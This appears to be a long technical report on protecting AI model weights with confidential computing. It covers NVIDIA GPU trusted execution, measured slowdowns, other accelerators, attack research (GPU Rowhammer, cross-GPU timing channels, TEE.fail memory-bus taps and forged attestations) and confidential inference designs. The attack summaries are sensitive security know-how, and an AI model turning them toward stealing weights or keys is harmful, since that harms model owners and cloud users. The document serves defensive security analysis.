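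In February 2026, NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained its first support that month for the link encryption needed to let a GPU read a virtual machine's private memory directly. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are working on this approach, called "trusted I/O," in which the virtual machine verifies the GPU before giving it access over a link encrypted in hardware. Trusted I/O relies on a standard called TDISP.

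Confidential mode also blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which normally lets a network card access GPU memory directly. Data going from a GPU in one server to a GPU in another therefore has to pass through both servers' main processors. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the effect on performance, which could be a serious obstacle for models spread over many servers.

Vera Rubin is the third generation. NVIDIA describes its NVL72 rack as a single security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. According to VentureBeat, the rack encrypts every bus and was the first to offer confidential computing at this scale. A model too big for eight GPUs could run inside one protected domain. However, these descriptions come from NVIDIA's announcements, and none of the independent benchmarks discussed below used Rubin.

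NVIDIA now supports three ways to deploy confidential computing: confidential virtual machines, containers that each run in their own protected environment, and the "bare metal" option from October 2026. With bare metal, the model's owner runs and verifies all the software on the server, and the company that provides the server is outside the trusted boundary.

### What the host still controls

The host starts the virtual machines, assigns GPUs to them, can shut everything down and can read the unprotected parts of the traffic. Gu and colleagues found that these parts include the headers and position markers in the queue of commands to the GSP. The host can therefore track when commands are issued, and by changing the markers it might reorder, repeat or skip some of them. It can't read or forge the commands' contents. Gu and colleagues reported this to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the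 headers too.

On a shared Blackwell server, the host also runs Fabric Manager, the program that sets up the partitions. A customer can verify the virtual machine and the GPUs, and check that the fabric reports itself as healthy. But Yin and Wang point out that the customer can't verify which version of Fabric Manager ran or where the switches send the traffic. Encryption on NVLink should limit the damage from wrong routing, but customers still have to trust the operator about part of the setup. A virtual machine with a single GPU and no NVLink avoids this problem.

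The operator can sometimes get in through the management software, even when the hardware works as designed. Many clouds use Kubernetes to run their customers' programs, and Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *EnclaveX*, warn that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine. Their system releases keys only to a specific attested application and turns off the functions that would let an administrator copy the application's memory.

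### What it costs in speed

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance with confidential computing on. In its own test, NVIDIA ran Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, on a B300 server with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests and two prompt lengths. Throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average loss of 3.9%. Only two of the 14 combinations of request count and prompt length reached 98% of normal throughput.

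Four other studies from 2026 found a much wider range. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented an H100 on Google Cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Schambach and colleagues used an H200, Asad and Grunseid up to eight B200s, and Yin and Wang mainly a B300. All four studies, like NVIDIA, used Intel TDX on the host, so the results may not carry over to AMD processors.

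| Study | GPUs | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, batches of 1 to 64 | About 39%, falling to 26% |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, light steady traffic | 1% |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | 13% |
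| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 28% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software, up to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched software | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched software | About 3% |

The first three rows differ from the published percentages because the table divides by the normal rate, as the other studies do. Wang and colleagues divide by the slower, confidential rate and report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%. Schambach and colleagues report overheads of 62.8% falling to 35.0%. They appear to have divided the same way as Wang and colleagues, judging by their figures for the delay between tokens, so their overheads are converted too.

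Users also wait longer for an answer to begin. On the H100, the average time to the first token rose by 22% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one. The larger model's throughput leveled off at 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress in confidential mode, while in normal mode it kept rising up to 40 requests and reached 1.01 per second. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity for similar setups.

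Confidential computing slows training more than it slows well-tuned inference. With eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that each training step took 11–13% longer in two of their tests. Steps took 24% longer when they trained a 41-billion-parameter model with an 8-bit number format. That format speeds up the arithmetic but not the encrypted traffic between GPUs, so that traffic takes up a larger share of each step.

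NVIDIA's figure is believable for well-tuned software because Asad and Grunseid got similar results with much the same patches. Someone who just switches on confidential mode in existing software should expect to lose far more, perhaps a third of throughput in bad cases. The measurements deserve some caution. Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once, during a limited period of access to the machine. Asad and Grunseid found that leftover state in a GPU could make a 2% loss look like 16%, so they restarted the machine before each run. Both pairs work at companies in the confidential computing business (Phala and Confidential.ai), although they reported their bad results.

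### Why computing is cheap and moving data is costly

Once the weights are in protected memory, the GPU can compute with them at nearly full speed because nothing there needs decrypting. Yin and Wang found that large matrix multiplications, the main arithmetic of AI models, ran at 99.8% of normal speed on a B300. A chain of 96,000 multiplications took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03. Asad and Grunseid found no increase in power use, and confidential mode reserved only 0.7 GB of a B200's 183 GB of memory.

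Confidential computing does slow data transfers between the virtual machine and the GPU. Yin and Wang measured a drop from 55.48 to 11.26 GB/s in transfers to the B300. The main processor has to encrypt each chunk in software, and Asad and Grunseid found that only about one core per GPU does this work at a time. Adding threads lowered the rate, from 10.2 GB/s with one thread to 5.4 GB/s with 16.

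Yin and Wang found that each new CUDA context, roughly a program's separate workspace on the GPU, added transfer capacity. On an RTX Pro 6000, a smaller Blackwell GPU, 24 contexts reached about 35 GB/s. They concluded that the secure channels set the limit, not the speed of the cipher. When they turned off the processor's fastest encryption instructions, they lost only 3.4%.

For inference, the fixed cost of each small interaction often matters more than the transfer rate. Asad and Grunseid measured the time to send the GPU one piece of work, which rose from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. That is tiny, but a model has to send many pieces for each step of its answer. In their example, Qwen3.5-9B needed about 185 per step:

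185 × 12.3 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

Confidential mode lengthened a step from 4.5 milliseconds to 6.8, which cut throughput by a third. The remedy is to record the sequence of work once, as what NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, and have the GPU replay it on a single command. In a simplified test, work took 2.41 times as long as normal in confidential mode when the pieces were sent one by one, but only 1.04 times as long with a full graph.

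The other big problem is the loss of overlap between copying and computation. Inference software normally copies the last token back to the host while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for the copy to finish, so the GPU sits idle. With vLLM, a widely used inference program, Yin and Wang got 4,522 tokens per second in normal mode and 3,550 in confidential mode. Just turning off the attempt to overlap raised the confidential figure to 4,104, recovering 57% of the loss.

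Their more ambitious fix moves the waiting to a separate thread. With 512 simultaneous requests, it raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, against 6,020 in normal mode. It therefore recovered about half of the gap and reached 92% of normal speed, which doesn't support the claim in their abstract that it recovers "up to 92%" of the gap.

Fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the running time as GPUs get faster. In one comparison, the same software lost about 10% of its performance on the RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. Mixture-of-experts models, such as the Gemma model in the table, send each token through only a few of their many parts. They also tend to lose more performance on a single GPU because they need more small exchanges with the host.

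With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that better software can't remove. Asad and Grunseid measured 11–18% less bandwidth between B200s, and small writes took about four times as long. This matters more when processing a long prompt, which involves a lot of traffic between GPUs, than when generating tokens one at a time, which involves little. In one series of tests with MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, the performance loss was 14.4% for 256-token answers but only 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss from encryption and still gave 94% of the throughput.

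### Loading 140 GB of weights

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has 140 GB of weights. The minimum loading time is the size divided by the transfer rate:

| Mode | Rate | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, B300 | 55.48 GB/s | 2.5 seconds |
| Confidential, B300, one context | 11.26 GB/s | 12.4 seconds |
| Confidential, B300, several processes | 34.18 GB/s | 4.1 seconds |
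| Confidential, lowest B200 figure | 3.5 GB/s | 40 seconds |

The last row uses a rate that Asad and Grunseid give alongside their multi-GPU tests. It is much lower than the roughly 10 GB/s they measured on a single GPU, and they don't explain the difference.

Ten extra seconds of loading hardly matter for a model that then runs for days, but real loading can take much longer because the software also has to read and arrange the files. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, which is about 63 GB, into a confidential B300 with vLLM's default loader. At 11.26 GB/s, the transfer alone would take under six seconds. They cut the total to 8.4 seconds by preparing several contexts in advance and loading through all of them at once. Faster loading makes a big difference to an operator who needs to replace a failed server or switch models quickly.

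The slowdown matters more for data that moves back and forth during use. Inference software often stores the KV cache, which holds intermediate results from earlier parts of a conversation, in host memory to free up space on the GPU. When Yin and Wang loaded the cache back onto the GPU in confidential mode, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning off overlap reduced it to 413. It's usually better to keep both the weights and the cache on the GPU if they fit.

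### Other accelerators

Among the accelerators used by leading American AI companies, only NVIDIA's GPUs appeared to have a TEE on the chip itself when elsiejang1 surveyed them in early 2026. elsiejang1 criticizes Google's and Amazon's chips for lacking memory encryption, but the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory either. A better test is whether the chip can shut out its own host and prove this to a remote customer.

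| Accelerator | Protection | As of |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin | TEE on the GPU, with its own attestation | December 2026 |
| Google TPU | Hardened servers that run only attested software; no TEE on the chip that customers can use, as far as is known | Early 2026 |
| AWS Trainium | Isolation and attestation by the surrounding server; no comparable TEE on the chip | Early 2026 |
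| AMD Instinct | Can join a confidential virtual machine over an encrypted link; no enclave on the GPU | Early 2026 |

Google's position is the least clear. At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative said that TPUs didn't yet support confidential computing on the chip. The next month, Google launched Private AI Compute, a service that processes users' private data on TPUs. Google says it extended its Titanium security hardware to TPUs, starting with the sixth generation, Trillium. The service's TPU servers run only attested software, administrators can't access running workloads, and the servers verify each other and encrypt the traffic between them. According to The Hacker News (2025), a user's device also verifies the service before sending a request, and the service discards the data when the session ends.

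These protections are serious, but they cover users' data in a service that Google designed and runs. They don't show that another AI company could rent TPUs and verify for itself that Google can't reach its weights. Google launched two newer chips in April 2026, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference, according to Capacity's *New Google Cloud TPUs could be ‘connective tissue’ for agentic AI* (2026). An AI company would need to ask Google whether either chip makes that verification possible.

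Google rents NVIDIA GPUs to customers who want a GPU they can attest. Google Cloud made confidential virtual machines with a single H100 generally available in July 2025. In June 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced that it had worked with Apple, Intel and NVIDIA on a platform for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop.

AWS relies on Nitro, its system for isolating customers from each other and from Amazon's staff. Nitro can verify a server's software before the weights are decrypted. But the survey found that Nitro's enclaves had historically covered only the main processor, so weights on a Trainium chip depend on the server around it for protection.

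AMD's approach uses TDISP, the same standard as trusted I/O. The main processor verifies an Instinct GPU, encrypts the link to it and brings it inside the confidential virtual machine's boundary. The protection depends on the main processor's TEE and on the link, since the GPU has no enclave of its own. AMD and AWS may well have added features since the survey, so a buyer should check the documentation for the exact chip.

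Researchers have also built TEEs for some other chips. Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 project that built confidential computing into Graphcore's AI accelerator. The researchers had more freedom to change that hardware than they would have had with an NVIDIA GPU.

These differences matter because large AI companies now use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on NVIDIA GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, and a thief needs to copy the weights from only one of them. A company could keep its most valuable models on the best-protected chips, but that gets harder as it spreads its work across chips from more suppliers. Official guidance was little help in early 2026 because NIST, the US standards agency, had not updated its confidential computing guidance since February 2023, five months before the H100 gained the feature. That guidance covered only main processors and virtual machines.

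## Which attacks defeat these protections?

Researchers have broken or weakened most of the protections described so far, at least in the laboratory. How much an attack matters depends largely on the access it requires. Some attacks require only control of the machine's software, while others require renting space on the same GPU or server as the victim. The most damaging one, TEE.fail, requires someone to open the server and plug in a device.

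### Software on the same machine

The hypervisor can't read a confidential virtual machine's memory, but it still schedules the virtual machine and delivers its interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and handle an event. In Heckler and WeSee, two attacks from 2024 that Gu and colleagues cite, a malicious hypervisor sends unexpected interrupts, and the virtual machine's own software reacts in ways that break its protection.

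A timeline on Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists several more attacks of this type. CacheWarp (2023) was the first software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP's guarantee of integrity, meaning that the host can't alter the virtual machine's data. HyperTheft (2024) extracted model weights by analyzing a protected program's encrypted memory. In February 2025, Google revealed that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check the signature on microcode, the processor's updatable instructions. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode underneath SEV-SNP.

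These attacks target the main processor, but they also endanger the weights, because the virtual machine handles the weights unencrypted and has the session keys.

Processor makers can usually fix such flaws with an update, and a model's owner can use attestation to keep weights off unpatched machines. The main danger is to owners who don't check, and to everyone until a fix exists.

### A neighbor that flips bits in GPU memory

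Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge, in closely packed rows of cells. If a program activates one row many thousands of times in quick succession, charge leaks from nearby rows and some of their bits flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets an attacker change data without permission to write to it. The chip regularly refreshes the charge in every row, so the attacker has to cause a flip before the next refresh.

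In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such flips on a standalone GPU, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card. They produced only eight, but a single flip cut accuracy by 56% to 80% in each of five image-recognition models. One flip can do this much damage because many models store each weight in a 16-bit format in which flipping the top exponent bit changes the value by a factor of 65,536. A weight of 0.5, for example, becomes 32,768.

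Later attacks targeted page tables, the records that determine which memory each program can use. GPUs keep these tables in their own memory, along with ordinary data. If the right bit flips, attackers can edit their own page table and then read and write everything in the GPU's memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this access to copy cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. It also changed a single instruction in NVIDIA's math library, which cut a model's accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. The attack also took control of the host computer.

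Two other attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, came out in April 2026. They could reach the host's memory only with the IOMMU off, according to news coverage that security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. The IOMMU limits which parts of host memory a device can access, and many machines come with it turned off.

NVIDIA's main advice was to turn on error correction, which stores check bits with the data. On these cards, it can repair one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two, but it may miss three or "repair" them wrongly. The early attacks caused too few flips to get past it. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then raised the number enormously and defeated error correction as well. They also compared the attacks' flip rates:

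| Attack | GPUs | Flips per GB, error correction off | Error correction during the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | 16 | Off | Ruined models' accuracy |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX A6000 | 18 | Off | Control of the host if the IOMMU is off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | 45 | Off | Access to all GPU memory; control of the host even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000 | 758 | Off | Control of the host if the IOMMU is off |
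| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,768–377,552 | On (A6000 only) | Repeated crashes; control of the host even with the IOMMU on |

With error correction on, GPUThor crashed the A6000 about once an hour. At typical repair times, that would keep a cloud server out of service about 23% of the time. Getting control of the GPU's memory took four days of preparation, but the final step took less than two minutes.

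None of these tests used confidential mode, which the cards in the table don't offer. Most GPUs that offer it use HBM, stacked memory inside the chip's package. The same research group found no flips on two data-center GPUs with HBM, the A100 and the A30, or on newer cards such as the L4 and L40.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that HBM is safe. NVIDIA's notice suggests that Rowhammer may affect Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, and *ColumnDisturb* (2025) reports bit flips from a related effect in four HBM2 chips. Those chips went one to four seconds without a refresh, far longer than in normal use. GPUBreach lists confidential mode's vulnerability as "Unknown." A confidential GPU normally serves a single customer, so another customer couldn't run an attack program on it. But if flips did occur, the H100's access control wouldn't detect them.

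### Neighbors that watch the clock

A customer can also learn about another customer's work on the same server by timing its own memory reads. Two GPUs in one server have separate memory, but both may use host memory through the same memory controller. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (November 2026), Song, Cao and colleagues showed that a customer on one GPU can detect a language model running on another, because the customer's reads from host memory take slightly longer while the model writes an answer. The duration of the slowdown shows roughly how long the answer was. Some models' refusals are much shorter than their answers, so the timing can also reveal that the model refused a request.

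This attack works only when the model keeps some of its data in host memory and writes to it steadily, and when requests arrive at least a couple of seconds apart. Even then, it failed on three of nine fresh runs of the larger models. Against vLLM with LMCache, an add-on that stores the KV cache in host memory, the attacker did no better than chance in four setups. Refusals were detectable on two Qwen models but not reliably on Llama, and not at all on Mistral, which mostly answered the forbidden requests at full length.

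Customers who share a GPU are more exposed. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one GPU into partitions that are supposed to be isolated. On the GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU with an Arm processor, the partitions still share a driver and the counters that trigger moves of data into GPU memory. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) shows that an attacker in one partition can time these moves to work out which language model is running in another. The attacker can also identify programs that a neighbor is running only on the Arm processor, with up to 89% accuracy.

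NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers don't share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse, but customers who chose partitions for isolation would probably want to know about it.

GPUs connected by NVLink can leak information through the link. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) found that some of NVIDIA's performance counters recorded every program's traffic on a shared link. The leak occurred even between separate virtual machines on Google Cloud. NVIDIA's newer drivers can restrict the counters, but cloud customers could install an older driver on their own machine.

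| Study | Hardware | What the attacker inferred | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | RTX PRO 5000 and 6000 | Length of a model's answer | Rank correlation of 0.99 for preset lengths, 0.71–0.80 for natural ones |
| Song and colleagues | RTX PRO 5000 and 6000 | Whether the model refused | 96% on a very small model, 65% and 82% in two runs of a larger one |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | GH200 | Which of 20 language models was running | 94%, or 72% on another provider's machine |
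| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | GH200 | Number of tokens processed | Within 4.6 tokens on average, for one small model |
| Zhang and colleagues | P100 and V100 | Which of 18 applications was running | 98% |
| Zhang and colleagues | V100 | Which 3D character another virtual machine was drawing | 88% |

None of these attacks reads model weights directly. All three teams also built covert channels, though, in which a program that already has a secret signals it to an accomplice next door. Sending the 140 GB of weights from the earlier example would take:

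- about 1,800 years between separate GPUs, at 20 bits per second
- a little over two years between GH200 partitions, at 15,500 bits per second
- about six months over NVLink, at roughly 70,000 bits per second

Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only 13 seconds on the slowest of these channels. So the realistic danger is an attacker stealing the key that unlocks the weights, though the attacker would first need a program inside the protected environment.

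Confidential mode was off in the two 2026 studies, and the GPUs in NVBleed don't have it. Confidential mode might not close these channels, since encryption doesn't hide timing. But it uses staging buffers for its transfers, and Song and colleagues found no signal when transfers went through an intermediate buffer. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) lists side-channel leakage during text generation among six open problems for confidential computing.

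### Hands on the hardware

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) showed that someone with physical access can cheaply defeat the latest server TEEs. The researchers placed a small device between a memory module and its slot to record traffic between the processor and DDR5 memory, the kind in current servers. Their setup used secondhand equipment and cost less than $1,000, while an earlier project had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, which a dishonest operator already has.

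The processor encrypts everything it sends to memory, but Intel's and AMD's server chips use deterministic encryption. The same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Fresh encryption would mix in something new each time. In this toy example, a program stores 0, then 1, then 0 again at one address:

| Value | Deterministic encryption | Fresh encryption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A7 | A7 |
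| 1 | 3C | 3C |
| 0 | **A7** | **F1** |

With deterministic encryption, an observer can see when two stored values are the same. An observer who also knows what the program stored at some point can recognize that value whenever it reappears. Over time, the observer can build a dictionary that translates ciphertext into readable data.

Digital signatures are vulnerable to this. To sign something, the software calculates a small table of values, then uses entries from it in an order that depends on a secret number. Someone who can recognize the entries can work out the secret number and then the signing key. Chuang and colleagues did this by observing only one signature.

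On Intel machines, attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on a single enclave signed by Intel. That enclave's key certifies the machine's other attestation keys. The researchers extracted it from fully updated machines that Intel's system rated as trusted, and could then sign a false attestation for any software on any computer, without using a TEE. They wrote on their website that they got attestation keys from fully updated machines "in some cases," as The Hacker News (2025) reported.

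On AMD's Zen 5 processors, researchers extracted a signing key that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but doesn't hide what travels over the memory bus.

Chuang and colleagues also defeated NVIDIA's attestation without attacking the GPU. A model's owner relies on software in the confidential virtual machine to pass on the right GPU's report. Attackers who can forge the processor's attestation can run their own software instead, and pass on a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. The team did this to two applications built with dstack, a confidential computing toolkit from Phala. Both applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection.

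An attacker could steal a model's weights this way, because the key service would accept the forged statement and send them the decryption key. The tapped machine can be outside the owner's data center. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to impersonate a trustworthy machine.

Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, came out a few weeks before TEE.fail. The group that developed TEE.fail also developed WireTap, while an independent team developed Battering RAM. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), both earlier attacks were specific to its older Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. Intel lists its 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected by TEE.fail, so moving to one of these newer servers doesn't solve the problem.

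TEE.fail didn't tap the GPU's own memory, which would be much harder because HBM has no slot to put a device in. A well-funded attacker could still target this memory, since the H100 doesn't encrypt it.

### Are physical attacks in scope?

According to *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced that it doesn't plan any mitigations, because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks. Intel took the same position. Both companies had published these limits before the attack, and they expect the data center's operator to provide physical security.

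Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator. They broke two such blockchain systems: BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars a month, and Secret, which protects its contracts with one master key stored in every participant's enclave. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* names training proprietary AI models as another use. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, agrees with the researchers that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that enclaves are supposed to handle.

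In a reader comment on Schneier's post, Rob Stubbs argued that TEEs are valuable against malicious software, but that a processor can't protect a whole server from physical attack. That would take the tamper protection found in hardware security modules, the specialized devices that banks and certificate authorities use to store keys.

The vendors are right about what they promise in their documents. But confidential computing is sold mainly on the claim that customers don't have to trust the cloud provider, and the provider's technicians can open the servers. It would be more accurate to promise protection from the provider's software and remote administrators. Customers who need more protection than that will need a source other than the processor.

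### How good are the remedies?

Encrypting the same data differently each time would stop the leak behind TEE.fail, but it adds a lot of overhead for large memories because the processor has to track extra information for each block of data. Intel's early SGX chips avoided deterministic encryption but supported only up to 512 MB of encrypted memory, while the server versions support up to 1 TB. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine, so existing servers will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

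In the meantime, software can add the freshness itself. A comment on Schneier's post quotes the researchers' suggestion to add a changing 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data so that ciphertext doesn't repeat. This would double the data's size, which is practical for encryption keys, but 140 GB of weights would grow to 280 GB.

**Integrity checking** adds a cryptographic tag to each block so the processor can detect changes. It wouldn't have stopped TEE.fail, which only reads memory, but it helps against attackers who alter memory or restore old contents (replay). It isn't clear how well current servers protect against replay. Asad and Grunseid describe TDX as detecting it, while Chuang and colleagues report that the move to server processors removed this protection. Integrity checking looks more promising against Rowhammer. The GPUBreach team concluded that tags on the GPU's page tables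 would completely stop its attack.

**Lists of trusted machines** are the most useful remedy available now. The verifier accepts attestations only from processors that someone has confirmed are in a secure building, so it rejects any signed with a key taken from a server that an attacker bought secondhand. Several blockchain projects have started to use such lists or to check that a machine belongs to a known cloud. An AI company could quite easily make a list for its own data centers because it already knows which machines it has. It could also record which GPUs are in each server and reject a report from a GPU outside that server.

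A list of machines is reliable only if the inspections behind it are. A key extracted from a listed machine would work anywhere, and the machine would still look normal to a remote verifier. The list must also be updated as technicians replace and move servers. Measuring a chip's distance by signal timing could provide another check on its location.

**Physical guarding** is therefore still necessary. The news report Schneier quotes describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, so occasional patrols won't do much against an insider. Cameras, locked racks and a rule against working on a server alone would make an attack considerably harder. Soldering the memory to the board would remove the slot that makes the attack convenient, but another commenter on Schneier's post pointed out that a remote customer has no good way to verify this. The tamper protection in the draft SL5 standard would go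 further. All of these measures work only if the operator wants them to.

### Which deployments are in danger?

An AI company that runs its models in its own well-guarded buildings is least exposed to these attacks. It has no outside customers on its machines, so attacks by other tenants mostly don't apply, and TEE.fail would require an insider or a break-in. Confidential computing still protects the weights from a remote intruder who takes over the host, as long as the company keeps its firmware up to date and checks attestations.

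Renting confidential GPUs from a large cloud provider is also reasonable for many owners, but they have to trust the provider's physical security. That security may be enough against an attacker at SL3, such as a criminal group without people on site. A state that could recruit a technician is a much greater threat, and an owner worried about one should at least insist on a list of known machines.

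Shared GPUs without confidential mode are in more immediate danger, particularly the workstation cards that Rowhammer affects. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that offered such cards with error correction off by default. Turning it on blocks the weaker attacks, but GPUThor showed that it isn't enough to stop a determined attacker on the same card. Valuable models therefore shouldn't run on these cards alongside other customers' workloads.

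TEE.fail most clearly undermines services that accept machines from anonymous operators. If a valid attestation is all that's required to join, someone with a tapped server can join too. An owner shouldn't send secret weights to such a service unless it restricts which machines can take part.

The same problem arises when a chip's owner is the suspect, as they would be under export rules or an international agreement on AI. A list of approved machines doesn't help, because the suspect's machines are on it. An inspector who relied on today's Intel attestation would be trusting a signature the owner could forge with less than $1,000 of equipment.

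## Can model weights stay secret while the model is running?

An accelerator needs an unencrypted copy of the model weights to answer a prompt, so keeping them secret during inference means controlling everything that can reach that copy. Confidential computing does this fairly well against remote intruders and a cloud provider's administrators, but not yet against a state that can get someone into the data center.

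Weights are more exposed during inference than during training, when they change constantly and stay in a few tightly controlled clusters. A finished model is copied to many machines, often rented ones, and sits in their memory for as long as it serves customers. Even so, most inference runs without confidential computing. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) attributes this to the slowdown, which it puts at about 10–20%.

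### A confidential inference service, step by step

The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic involves three parties who don't have to trust each other: the model's owner, the customer and the cloud provider. It works like this:

1. The owner encrypts the weights with one key, then encrypts that key with a second key held by a key service. The encrypted files can now sit in ordinary cloud storage.
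2. The provider's software on the host starts a small program inside a TEE. The program can communicate with the outside world only through a fixed tunnel to the host.
3. The program copies in the encrypted weights and sends the key service an attestation in return for the weights' key.
4. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE and loads the model.
5. A customer's software gets an attestation from the program, checks it, and encrypts a prompt with the public key in it.
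6. The program decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer. The host passes both messages along without being able to read them.

In a simpler version, the provider decrypts the prompts and hands them to the TEE. The provider can then read the prompts, but still not the weights.

Much depends on where the key service runs:

| Location of the key service | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
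| The cloud provider's own key service | Easy to set up, and may already support attestation | The provider, or a thief with the owner's account, can release the key |
| A machine run by the model's owner | The provider can't edit the access rules | The owner has to build it securely and check attestations correctly |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage |

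With the last option, engineers may have to keep a TEE running all the time with the key in its encrypted memory. For especially risky models, the owner can also keep the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights, so that an intruder would have few chances to request the key.

The program inside the TEE can't contain any of the owner's secrets, because the provider could take the program apart and find them. All parties should be able to read its source code, but they also need to know that the running version came from that code. A provider that builds the program could add a hidden function that copies out the weights. A reproducible build solves this problem because each party can compile the same source code and get an identical file. The owner also has to make sure the key service refuses any TEE started in debug mode, because the host can watch what happens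 inside it.

### Native support or a bridge

The design can bring the accelerator inside the protected boundary in two ways. In one, the native approach, the accelerator has its own TEE. The strongest version of this approach sends the weights' key only to the accelerator, so the host handles only ciphertext and needs no TEE. NVIDIA's GPUs use the more common version, which also needs a TEE on the host's main processor. An attacker who breaks that TEE can get the weights without attacking the GPU.

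The bridge approach is for accelerators that have no TEE or don't use it. The main processor's TEE takes sole control of the accelerator and treats it as an extension of itself. Hardware can allow only the processor cores that run the TEE to access the accelerator. Alternatively, the owner can treat a whole virtual machine as the TEE and attach the accelerator to it, but this adds an entire operating system to the trusted computing base.

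The bridge's main weakness is that the weights travel unencrypted from the main processor to the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the approach "not airtight." Jain and colleagues cite an attack called Hermes, in which an observer could reconstruct a neural network exactly by recording the traffic on the PCIe connection. A bridge alone also does not isolate the accelerator's memory or turn off its debugging tools.

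Encrypting the link, as AMD does for its Instinct GPUs, removes the main weakness, but the security still depends on the CPU, so native support is better for owners who can choose.

Neither approach encrypts the weights in the accelerator's memory while the model runs. Jain and colleagues built the CloakLM software to make a stolen copy of that memory harder to use. Inference programs normally store weights in large, regular blocks, which lets a thief work out the model's structure from the raw bytes. CloakLM shuffles the weights and scatters them across physical memory, while keeping them in the right order for the model. It needs no special hardware, but an attacker who takes over the host's operating system can find the map needed to reassemble the weights. CloakLM's designers aim only to make theft harder.

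### What Apple, Google and Meta run

Apple, Google and Meta already use attested servers to keep users' prompts private from the companies themselves. People in the field often call these services private AI clouds. A phone checks the server's attestation, encrypts the request so that only an approved server can read it, and sends it off. As of late 2025, outsiders could check the services to different degrees:

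| Service | What it handles | What outsiders could examine | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | AI requests too demanding for the device | A research environment and parts of the source code | Builds not fully reproducible |
| Google Private AI Compute | Private data processed on TPUs | A summary of an outside audit | No published source code |
| Meta Private Processing | AI features in WhatsApp | Two detailed audits | Builds not fully reproducible |

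Apple's service also hides who sent each request, using relays run by two other companies, Cloudflare and Fastly, to remove the user's internet address before the request reaches Apple. The relay operators can see where a request came from but can't read it. An attacker who has broken into one of Apple's servers therefore can't steer a particular person's requests to that server.

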